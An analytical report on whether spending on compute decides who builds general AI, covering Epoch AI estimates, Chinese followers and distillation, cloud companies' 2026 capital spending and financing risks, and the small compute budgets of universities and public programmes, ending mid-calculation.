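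In a 2025 study of compute thresholds, Epoch AI found that only three notable models in a typical year since 2010 used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Epoch also projected that the cluster behind the largest run of 2030 would cost $200 billion, with a low scenario of $30 billion and a high one of $1 trillion. In the low scenario, disappointing progress discourages investors, and only one or two developers keep spending at that level.

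### Better methods, people and data

The compute needed for a given ability changes over time, though the argument so far treats it as fixed. According to Epoch AI's summary, the price of using a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. This is the price of inference, so it reflects cheaper chips and smaller models as well as better training. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so a developer can evidently make progress without a bigger final run.

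OpenAI found a cheaper recipe partly by paying for more experiments. Its projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so it didn't save money overall.

To estimate roughly how much better methods help a smaller competitor, suppose that they cut the compute needed for any given ability to a third each year, that everyone learns them at once, and that chips keep improving at the current rate. A developer with a constant budget then gets about 4.5 times as much out of it each year. With 1% of the leader's budget, it reaches the leader's present level in about three years, which is quick enough to worry anyone who hopes that high costs will keep general AI in a few hands. But the leader uses the same methods and also multiplies its compute by five each year, so the gap between them grows over those three years.

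Spending on compute would not decide who builds general AI if better methods made extra compute nearly useless, or if a small group found a very powerful method and kept it secret. Both are possible, but the second is hard to imagine at a university, which would normally publish the method and so make it available to the companies with the most chips.

Organisations also need skilled researchers to decide which experiments to run, and money only partly meets that need. In an older study of models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI attributed 29% to 49% of development costs to research staff and 47% to 67% to hardware. Compute's share has probably grown since. At Anthropic, it made up about 70% of estimated expenses in 2025, with staff and everything else making up the rest. Good researchers make each chip more productive, but they also want to work where they can test their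 ideas, which gives organisations with chips an advantage in hiring.

Spending on compute also affects how much data developers need and how much they can produce. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and that training smaller models on more text gave better results from the same compute. Developers with more compute therefore need more data to use it well. They now generate some of that data with their own models, which also requires chips.

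### DeepSeek and the cost of following

The best-known evidence against the idea that spending on compute decides who builds general AI comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, came out a month later and came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. Many people concluded that American companies had been wasting their money.

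The $5.6 million figure excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek acknowledged in its report. If final training runs made up the same share of research compute spending at DeepSeek as at the three companies in Denain and Wu's study, DeepSeek's total would have been between $25 million and $58 million. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the real share. Even $58 million is very little compared with what OpenAI spends, so the objection still holds.

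Other Chinese developers have since done the same. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Z.ai's research compute budget in the year to June 2025 was about a twenty-third of what OpenAI spent in 2024. Both companies have presumably spent more since then.

However, these companies got there later, which is cheaper. Denain and Wu list several reasons: ideas spread through publications and rumours, and a follower can study a finished model's behaviour, or learn that something is possible and stop spending money on the alternatives. If so, followers should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence is weak either way.

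A follower can also train its model on the answers of the leader's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot, another Chinese developer, did. The evidence that Z.ai used distillation is much weaker. One of its models often identified itself as Claude, but it could have learned that from AI-written text on the web.

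In September 2026, three US security agencies officially accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

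If the American official is right, cheap Chinese models depend on expensive American ones, so their low cost is weak evidence of what it costs to develop a capability first. If distillation is a minor factor, the Chinese developers are very efficient, and an efficient developer might one day take the lead on a modest budget. The public evidence doesn't settle this. The 13 million exchanges show that MiniMax used distillation on a large scale, but not how much that improved its models.

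So far, the leaders have been the big spenders. But a lag of six or seven months is short, and a leader that had a setback or paused could lose its place to a follower with far less compute. That follower would probably also be a company, so DeepSeek casts more doubt on the need for enormous budgets than on the conclusion that a company will build general AI.

### Renters in the lead, owners behind

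If buying chips decided the matter, the companies that own the most would make the best models. Five cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's summary. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little. Epoch AI estimates how much the main developers use, whoever owns it:

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of the compute |
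|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company |

The three developers at the top of this table also make the three strongest public models, which supports the premise, but their order by compute doesn't match their order by model strength. Anthropic ranked above Google on Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026, although Google DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. The estimate for Anthropic is also uncertain, because it relies mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's electrical capacity at about three-quarters of its own. Anthropic's reported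 cloud spending that year was only 42% of OpenAI's.

Anthropic has grown despite renting its compute. It spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The first sum was small by the standards of large cloud companies. Anthropic's models attracted customers and investors, whose money bought more compute, which it used to build better models. Compute and success are therefore linked partly because a developer with a good model can raise the money for chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as its test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth, even for developers whose spending plans far exceed their profits.

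Unlike renting a few chips by the hour, renting on this scale requires large financial commitments. Almazora reports that Anthropic must pay about 80% of the $518 billion in commitments in its draft filing whether or not it uses the computing power. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that its expected spending had passed $895 billion by November. Its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also its investors, customers and competitors. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in the filing that these suppliers could put their own needs first. Anthropic has begun leasing dedicated data centres through other partners to reduce the risk, which suggests that even a successful renter wants more control over its machines.

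Meta is the clearest case of a company spending heavily without taking the lead. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI laboratory had about five-sixths as much computing power as Anthropic, and the ranges overlap so much that the two may have had the same amount. Meta got a weaker return on its total spending partly because many of its chips do other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show. But Epoch AI tried to leave those chips out of its estimate, and what remained would still have been enough to train a leading model. Meta must have lacked something else, most likely the right people or methods.

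Amazon supplied chips for a leading model, Claude, but Anthropic owns it. By the end of 2025, Amazon's Indiana campus held about 700,000 of its own Trainium2 chips, equal in computing power to some 470,000 H100s, and Anthropic was the main or only user. Amazon earns rent and owns a stake in Anthropic, but it doesn't decide what Claude is for.

SpaceXAI may be the strongest evidence that compute is not enough. It trained the largest model in Epoch AI's summary and runs the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. But its models have not led for long, and a rival with better models could make more money from the chips than their owner could. Its parent company now rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of it between May and October 2026.

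A developer needs more than compute to build general AI, and it doesn't have to own the chips. But it probably does need access to a great deal of compute to get there first, at least with anything like today's methods, because no developer has taken a clear lead without it and the amount required keeps rising. An outsider would need access to something like a million H100-equivalents, which would cost about $50 billion to build at New Carlisle's prices, and people who could do more with them than Meta has. Compute matters less for an organisation content to come second, which may need only a small fraction of the leader's compute if it can wait half a year.

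## What the large cloud companies spend and how they pay for it

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on lasting assets in 2026. That is more than fourteen times the roughly $50 billion that a million H100-equivalents would cost at New Carlisle's prices. *Follow the CAPEX* (Charles Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally by an angel investor, reports that the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

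| Capital expenditure, $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (October guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 58 | 48 | 78 | 128 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 28 | 41 | 76 | 118 | about 170 |
| Total (approximate) | 150 | 150 | 245 | 410 | 720–740 |

The figures up to 2025 come from the companies' financial reports. Those for 2026 are guidance, meaning forecasts that managers give to investors. Spending was almost the same in 2022 and 2023, and the companies plan to spend almost five times that much in 2026.

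Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, repeated the $220 billion spending figure on a call with investors in October, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. In February he had planned to spend $200 billion. Alphabet left its spending range unchanged in October. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), and Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. To meet these plans, the four companies would have to spend at least $205 billion in the last three months of the year.

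The companies don't all count spending in the same way. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so its first quarter of fiscal 2027 is July to September 2026. The table uses calendar years. Finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, are harder to adjust for. Microsoft includes new finance leases in its total and Meta includes repayments on its finance leases, while Amazon's guidance covers only cash.

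Microsoft's third-quarter spending was $45.2 billion in total but $39.4 billion in cash, according to *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* by the Chinese financial outlet Gelonghui (格隆汇, 2026). Amazon's was $78.7 billion by Fitzgerald's count, which includes finance leases, and $75.9 billion according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). Using the lower figures changes the four companies' total for the quarter only slightly, from $210 billion to about $202 billion.

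### What the money buys

Alphabet gives the clearest breakdown of its spending on technical infrastructure. In the third quarter, about 65% went on servers and networking equipment and the rest on data centres. Alphabet expects the equipment to last six years and the data centres between seven and 40.

Microsoft similarly spent about three-quarters of its total for the quarter on short-lived assets, mainly processors (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). Microsoft also said that memory and storage had become more expensive, so some of the increase in its spending pays for higher prices rather than more computing power.

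Much of the equipment's cost has yet to reduce the companies' profits, because accountants spread the price of a server over its useful life as an annual charge called depreciation. If Alphabet spends about $130 billion on servers and networking in 2026, that will add nearly $22 billion a year to its depreciation. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company's total depreciation in the third quarter was $8.4 billion, or about $33 billion at an annual rate, up 49% from a year earlier. A government that bought a similar cluster would also have to replace most of the expensive parts within about six years.

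Companies often measure their data centres by electrical power, since power is the main limit on how fast they can build. Amazon and Microsoft each added at least a gigawatt in the last quarter of 2025, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026), which estimates capital costs at $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt. That figure leaves out custom AI chips, such as those Amazon and Google design, and estimates for other projects are about twice as high.

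### How much of it is for AI

Capital expenditure is a poor measure of what these companies spend on trying to build general AI. Amazon's total includes warehouse robots and satellites. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, or about 65%. Cloud companies also spend a lot on ordinary computing, such as storing a bank's records or running a shop's website. They often use their AI chips for less ambitious work than general AI, as Meta does for advertising.

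None of the four companies publishes how much of its capital expenditure goes to AI, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If we take the middle of each company's 2026 range and subtract 35% of Amazon's total, about $650 billion remains, or nearly 90% of the four companies' spending. This estimate is probably too high, because it counts all data centre spending as AI spending.

A stricter method counts only the short-lived equipment. Using Alphabet's share of 65% for AWS, Alphabet and Meta, and Microsoft's own share of three-quarters, gives about $440 billion, or 60% of the total. This leaves out the buildings AI needs but includes some servers that do ordinary work. A reasonable middle figure is three-quarters of the total, or about $550 billion, but it could easily be wrong by $100 billion either way.

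Spending on AI is also hard to separate from spending on ordinary computing. Jassy says that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of AWS's ordinary services, so AI may be the reason AWS needs a server that runs conventional databases. Some AI hardware never appears in capital expenditure. Alphabet now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, and it counts unsold goods as inventory. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

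Much less than $550 billion goes to developing new models. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If all the AI spending were split the same way, about $275 billion would go to research. The real amount is probably far lower, because most of the cloud companies' customers only use existing models. The cloud companies also rent some of the research capacity to other developers.

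The larger total still matters because a company can use a chip to answer users' questions today and for a training run next month, if it is willing to turn some customers away. The $550 billion is therefore better understood as what companies add each year to the resources they could use to build general AI, if they decided it was worth it.

### Profits, loans and new shares

These companies had very profitable businesses before the AI boom. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft made an operating profit of $45.9 billion, Alphabet $40.6 billion and Amazon $28.1 billion. Meta (2026) reported $13.0 billion, and would have made about $22.9 billion without the cost of settling lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. The four companies' reported profits total about $128 billion.

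Much of the profit comes from advertising, office software and ordinary cloud computing. Google's services division, which includes search and YouTube, made $39.2 billion of operating profit in the quarter. Google earns this money from advertisers, while a start-up with equally good researchers would have to raise it from investors.

The companies also expect much more revenue, and customers have already signed contracts for a lot of it. A company's backlog is the value of work that customers have ordered but it hasn't yet delivered. Microsoft's was $677 billion in October, AWS's was $578 billion and Alphabet's was $568 billion. The total of $1.8 trillion is about two and a half times what the four companies plan to spend in 2026, but it covers many years and includes ordinary software subscriptions.

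Profits no longer cover all the spending. Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of debt in the third quarter, sold $12.4 billion of new shares and bought back none. In June it had announced an $84.8 billion share sale, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, according to Gerut (2026) in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Alphabet's long-term debt has grown nearly sixfold in a year, according to an analysis on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧*.

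Alphabet has committed to spend more than it has borrowed. In a quarterly filing that Rijo (2026) examines in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, Alphabet lists $924 billion of purchase commitments, which cover chips, servers and electricity but also video rights. It has signed another $130.5 billion of leases that haven't started. The purchase commitments alone exceed its backlog of signed customer contracts by more than $350 billion, so Alphabet is counting on search advertising, or on customers who haven't signed yet, to pay for the rest.

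Some arrangements keep spending off a company's own books for years. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it has agreed to put in 20% of the money. Other investors provide the remaining $33 billion. Meta has agreed to rent the sites from 2028 and 2029, and its rent will pay those investors back.

### Deals with OpenAI and Anthropic

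AI developers supply a large part of the cloud companies' expected revenue. In January 2026, Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog. Most of OpenAI's share came from an agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft kept a stake of about 27% in OpenAI's for-profit arm but gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

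OpenAI quickly used its new freedom, agreeing in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. Amazon (2026) lists it again among the customers that signed new AWS agreements in autumn 2026. Meta is on the same list, so one of the four companies now rents computing from another.

Anthropic, too, buys computing power from companies that invest in it. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Anthropic committed to using 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium chips. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

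Under Microsoft's agreement with Anthropic, for example, Microsoft buys shares in Anthropic, which uses that money, along with money from customers and other investors, to rent Microsoft's machines. Microsoft adds the promised rent to its backlog, which makes it easier to justify building more data centres. Both the rent and the value of the shares depend on Anthropic doing well. If Anthropic fails, Microsoft loses on both and still has to pay for the data centres.

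In its results for the second quarter (2026), Amazon reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its normal business, mainly because its investments in Anthropic had risen in value. Amazon can't spend such gains on chips unless it sells some of the shares or borrows against them, and the gains can reverse. Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its investments in the third quarter, after its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic lost value, according to 정 (2026), in *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락*.

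Cloud companies also help developers without lending or investing money. Alphabet has guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of costs for other companies' data centres and power equipment, so it must step in if a tenant stops paying. A lender who wouldn't trust a young AI company with a 15-year lease may well accept the lease if Alphabet guarantees it.

Stargate adds computing power from outside the four companies. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, announced it at the White House in January 2025. They said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI. The plan relied on private money, with SoftBank responsible for the finance and OpenAI for the operations. In September 2025 the partners added five sites, which brought their plans to nearly seven gigawatts of capacity and more than $400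 billion over three years.

These are plans, so they are more like contract ceilings and budget requests than money already spent. They work out to about $57 billion per gigawatt, roughly twice S&P Global's estimate, so estimates of computing power based on announced dollars are uncertain.

Stargate nevertheless shows that the four companies' total understates what the private sector can spend. The research firm TrendForce puts 2026 capital expenditure at $957 billion for nine companies, including these four, as Telecompaper reports in *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The other five, Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, would together account for more than $200 billion.

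### Whether the spending can last

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on property and equipment. The four companies had a combined free cash flow of $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. The figure for the year to June was still $150.6 billion, so most of the fall was recent.

Amazon's free cash flow has fallen most steeply. It dropped from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, according to its annual results, and was minus $42.4 billion in the year to September 2026. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time in at least a decade, according to The News International's *Alphabet shares fall as AI spending forecast climbs to $205bn* (2026). In the third quarter, Alphabet's fell further to minus $9.1 billion and Meta's was minus $2.1 billion.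 Microsoft was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow that quarter.

Some of this is temporary, since Alphabet's third-quarter figure includes a $5.2 billion European fine and $3.2 billion spent building up inventory. Without those two items, its free cash flow would have been only slightly negative. But Alphabet plans to spend at least $12 billion more in the fourth quarter than in the third, so the improvement may not last long.

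Investors have reacted differently to each company. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading when it published its results, and Amazon's fell 7%, while Microsoft's rose. Luke Lango, an analyst whom Gerut quotes, called Alphabet's trouble "a 'how do we pay for it' problem not a 'nobody wants it' problem". That seems right on the evidence so far, though a company with plenty of customers can still run out of willing lenders.

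The Bank of England is more worried about the financial system than about any one company. Its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. The Bank expects large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

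The Bank also put these companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. That figure adds up debts and promises, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and is not a forecast of losses. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the six companies it covers as the four in the table plus Oracle and SpaceX. Unlike most people who comment on AI spending, the Bank has nothing to sell, though its job is to look for risks, which gives it some reason to stress the dangers.

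Forecasters mostly expect spending to rise further in 2027:

- Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely for the four companies, unless AI developers seriously slow their pace. He invests in start-ups and makes fun of the spending, so he has no obvious reason to flatter the companies.
- TrendForce expects its nine companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion, 60% more than in 2026. It had earlier forecast growth of 50%. It sells research to the electronics industry, which benefits when people expect strong demand for servers and parts.
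- Morgan Stanley expected $1.2 trillion of cloud spending worldwide, according to a September headline on Yicai, a Chinese business site. Investment banks earn fees when companies borrow or sell shares to pay for data centres.
- Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Gerut gives $300 billion for Alphabet without naming a forecaster. Managers want investors to believe that demand is strong, and they also know more about their own orders than anyone else does.

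The forecasts cover different groups of companies, which explains much of the gap between them. They are also less independent than they look, because all the outside forecasters start from what the companies tell them. If the companies cut their spending plans, the forecasts would probably all fall together.

To spend $1 trillion in 2027, the companies would need about $270 billion more than in 2026. If their operations didn't bring in that much extra cash, the companies would have to borrow the rest or raise it by selling shares. The bond market could probably supply $270 billion, which is less than the six companies in the Bank of England's report are due to raise in 2026. But the companies would need that money on top of what they already borrow, and interest rates have been rising.

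### The case for carrying on

The best argument for continuing to spend is that customers are buying the extra capacity. In the third quarter, revenue grew 39% at AWS, 48% at Microsoft's cloud service Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. Together they took in about $110 billion, about $39 billion more than a year earlier. Their owners' capital expenditure rose by about $80 billion over the same period, but this gap is less worrying because a server bought this year should earn revenue for about six years.

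AWS and Google Cloud are also profitable, with operating profits of $17.8 billion and $11.1 billion in the quarter. These profits account for depreciation on machines in use, but not on equipment ordered and not yet installed. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply, and Jassy said customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it.

The cloud companies invest in the developers that rent their machines, so some of their cloud revenue is their own money coming back, but probably not most of it. Anthropic's compute bill for the quarter was nearly $10 billion. Even if all of it had gone to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, it would have made up less than a tenth of their cloud revenue. It would account for a larger share of the growth in that revenue, though, and a much larger share of the backlog. The failure of a big AI developer would therefore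 threaten their plans for 2027 more than their present business.

Jassy calls AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and says Amazon can afford its plans. He expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would take its annual revenue from $184 billion to about $360 billion, and thinks it could reach $1 trillion within five to ten years. He has a strong incentive to be optimistic in front of shareholders. He also has a defensive reason to spend, because Amazon could permanently lose customers if a rival had chips available and it didn't.

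Meta has less to show for its spending so far. It earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, which grew 26%, and has no large cloud business. Its new Muse AI models are expensive to run, and Meta is counting on making them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the company, says he is working towards "personal superintelligence for everyone". Of the four companies' spending, Meta's is therefore the closest to a direct bet on very advanced AI, and the easiest to imagine being cut if Zuckerberg changed his mind.

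A fall in investment would slow the companies down, but it would not quickly end their advantage. The chips they have already installed would remain in use for several years. Over the past year, the four companies' operations also brought in $62 billion more in cash than the companies spent on property and equipment, so in principle the group could keep spending at that rate without borrowing. Even if they halved their 2026 plans, they would still spend about $365 billion a year, far more than any government has budgeted for AI.

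OpenAI and Anthropic would be in more danger from a crash. They have no search engine or office software to support them, and they have promised to pay for much of their computing power whether or not they use it. A crash could therefore move the lead from independent developers to Google or Microsoft, so a company would still be ahead. A severe crash might also lead governments to rescue a developer or buy its data centres cheaply, which could give them computing power they had been unwilling to build themselves.

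## What universities and public research computing can contribute

Amazon's campus in Indiana holds about 700,000 AI chips, while an academic AI researcher can typically use about four. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. Most could use four graphics processors (GPUs, the most common AI chips) for days at a time. Better-equipped researchers could use four for weeks, or eight to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for renting chips in the cloud.

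The sample is small. The team recruited respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and academic chat groups, so people unhappy with their chips may have been more likely to answer. The exceptions included a professor at an American liberal arts college who had four gaming chips in a desktop computer, and a Swiss respondent who looked forward to sharing 10,000 H100s with the country's other universities.

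*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) searched 34,828 papers accepted at eight AI conferences between 2022 and 2024 and found 5,889 about foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. The median number of GPUs reported was four, but only about one paper in six gave a number, so the researchers also surveyed 229 lead authors. Where survey answers could be compared with papers, 46% of the lead authors had used more GPUs than their paper reported and 15% had used fewer.

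Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 5,360 stated the type and number of GPUs used. The median computing speed for these papers rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, about the speed of four A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100.

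That is nearly a 14-fold increase in five years, mostly from newer chips. Over the same period, the compute used to train frontier models grew fivefold each year, or about 3,000-fold in total. Longer training runs account for only a factor of about five in that growth, so the typical researcher fell much further behind despite getting much better equipment. Both samples include papers by companies, but academics wrote most of the papers in Hao and colleagues' study.

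### Measuring the compute divide

The term "compute divide" comes from Ahmed and Wahed. They measured how far each AI conference diverged after 2012 from a comparison built by combining data from other computer science conferences.

This design makes it fairly believable that deep learning helped large firms and elite universities pull ahead. The evidence that compute was the reason is weaker, because the study did not count chips. It relied on the words in papers, which showed that large firms published more on deep learning than universities did. Firms also had more private data and paid higher salaries, and either could have had a similar effect.

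Besiroglu and colleagues examined the hardware used in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a major AI conference. Teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams used. Around 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team.

The difference was even larger for big models. Of the 23 models released in 2022 with more than a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), industry laboratories working alone made 16, and academic laboratories working alone made one. The largest language-style model from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which works on proteins. It used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest model, and the team had to borrow a US government supercomputer to train it.

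Hao and colleagues later found no significant difference between the numbers of GPUs reported in academic and industrial papers, but such comparisons leave out most of the gap because companies publish many small studies and disclose little about their biggest training runs. Even among published papers, Chen and colleagues found that those with industry authors reported more powerful hardware. Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2025 includes only one that a university made alone.

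### Why universities have so few chips

The most obvious reason is that grants are small. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American academic research, gives at most $4 million per grant through its programme for buying scientific instruments. At New Carlisle's prices, that buys about 80 H100-equivalents. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) asks for $20 million for the whole programme, enough for five grants of that size across all the sciences.

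Grants have also become harder to win. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal year 2025 and that its success rate fell from 26% to 19%. The best-funded computing departments are growing, but those near the bottom in funding have hardly grown.

Universities mostly buy chips rather than rent them, because renting for years costs more. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a server with eight A100s at under $200,000, against about $650,000 to reserve one from Amazon for five years. As a result, universities have many small clusters with a lot of users. One researcher in their survey sometimes waited two or three days for chips, and another said waits were much longer before conference deadlines. At 41% of the respondents' institutions, a job couldn't run across several servers at once, which usually limits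 it to eight chips or fewer.

Even a professor who got 10,000 chips would need people to run them. Chips fail during long training runs, and engineers have to find the faults and restart the work. Doctoral students usually work alone or in small teams, and a student who spent three years maintaining a cluster would have little to put in a thesis. In Hao and colleagues' survey, the median project had four contributors and took about four months.

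Companies can also outbid universities for people with this expertise. Ahmed and Wahed point out that because deep learning is still poorly understood, much of the skill comes from experience and isn't in textbooks. A university that loses an experienced professor to a company can't easily replace what that person knew.

However, in an older survey of more than 400 AI researchers by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, respondents named talent as a constraint more often than compute. Academics and industry researchers reported similar hardware use. *Resource Democratization* reports the same pattern from more than 500 responses, possibly from the same survey.

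These answers are good evidence that chips aren't the main obstacle to most AI research, but poor evidence about frontier models, because researchers usually choose projects that their equipment can handle. Respondents to CSET's survey who used the most compute were also the most worried about running short.

### What public programmes provide

NSF asked for $655 million for AI in fiscal year 2027. It had asked for the same amount for 2026, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, and planned to spend $636 million in 2024. The Association of American Universities, a lobby group, puts the annual figure at about $700 million in its *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026).

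The four large cloud companies spend roughly an estimated $550 billion a year, which means they spend as much as NSF's $655 million for AI in less than 11 hours. If NSF used all of that money to rent chips, it could pay for about one final training run the size of Grok 4's, with little or nothing left for experiments. In practice the money also has to cover research grants, teaching and laboratories in fields from biology to engineering.

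NSF's 2027 budget request protects AI while cutting much else. The agency would get about $4 billion in ordinary funding, less than half of the $8.75 billion that Congress enacted for 2026. It also requested $900 million for an Antarctic research ship, more than it requested for AI. In April 2026 a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion instead of the $4 billion (FABBS, *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF*, 2026).

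The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, or NAIRR, is the main national scheme for giving academics computing power. It pools time on machines that belong to universities, federal agencies and companies, so it has no single stock of chips to compare with a company's. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators over two and a half years.

In September 2026, NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to make the pilot permanent. According to UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, the new operations centre will coordinate the machines' owners, build a single website for applicants and help users. This is useful, but $7 million a year for coordination does little to increase the number of chips.

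Another new programme, NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), offers about ten groups of universities and their partners between $4 million and $12 million each over five years. NSF will pay for staff and training, but states, companies and donors must pay for the computing. NSF pays for some hardware elsewhere, and has requested $81 million for 2027 to continue building a national supercomputing facility led from the University of Texas.

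Researchers can also apply for time on existing national machines through the NSF's ACCESS programme, whose current award ends in 2027. Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on these machines between 2014 and 2023. Shared computing has therefore helped the better-off universities most, though they also have more researchers who need it.

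### How long a frontier run would take

New York has done more than most states to build computing power for university research. Its Empire AI consortium of universities has more than $500 million in public and private funding, according to Hoodline (2026). UBNow's *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online* (2026) reports that the consortium's second machine, Beta, cost $40 million and came fully online in August 2026. Empire AI says Beta has 288 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and 11 times the training capacity of its first system, Alpha.

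Alpha started with 104 H100s, according to Columbia University's *Empire AI* page, so Beta should be equal to about 1,140 of them. If it ran at 40% of its peak speed, a run the size of Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) would take:

(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (1,140 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 35 years

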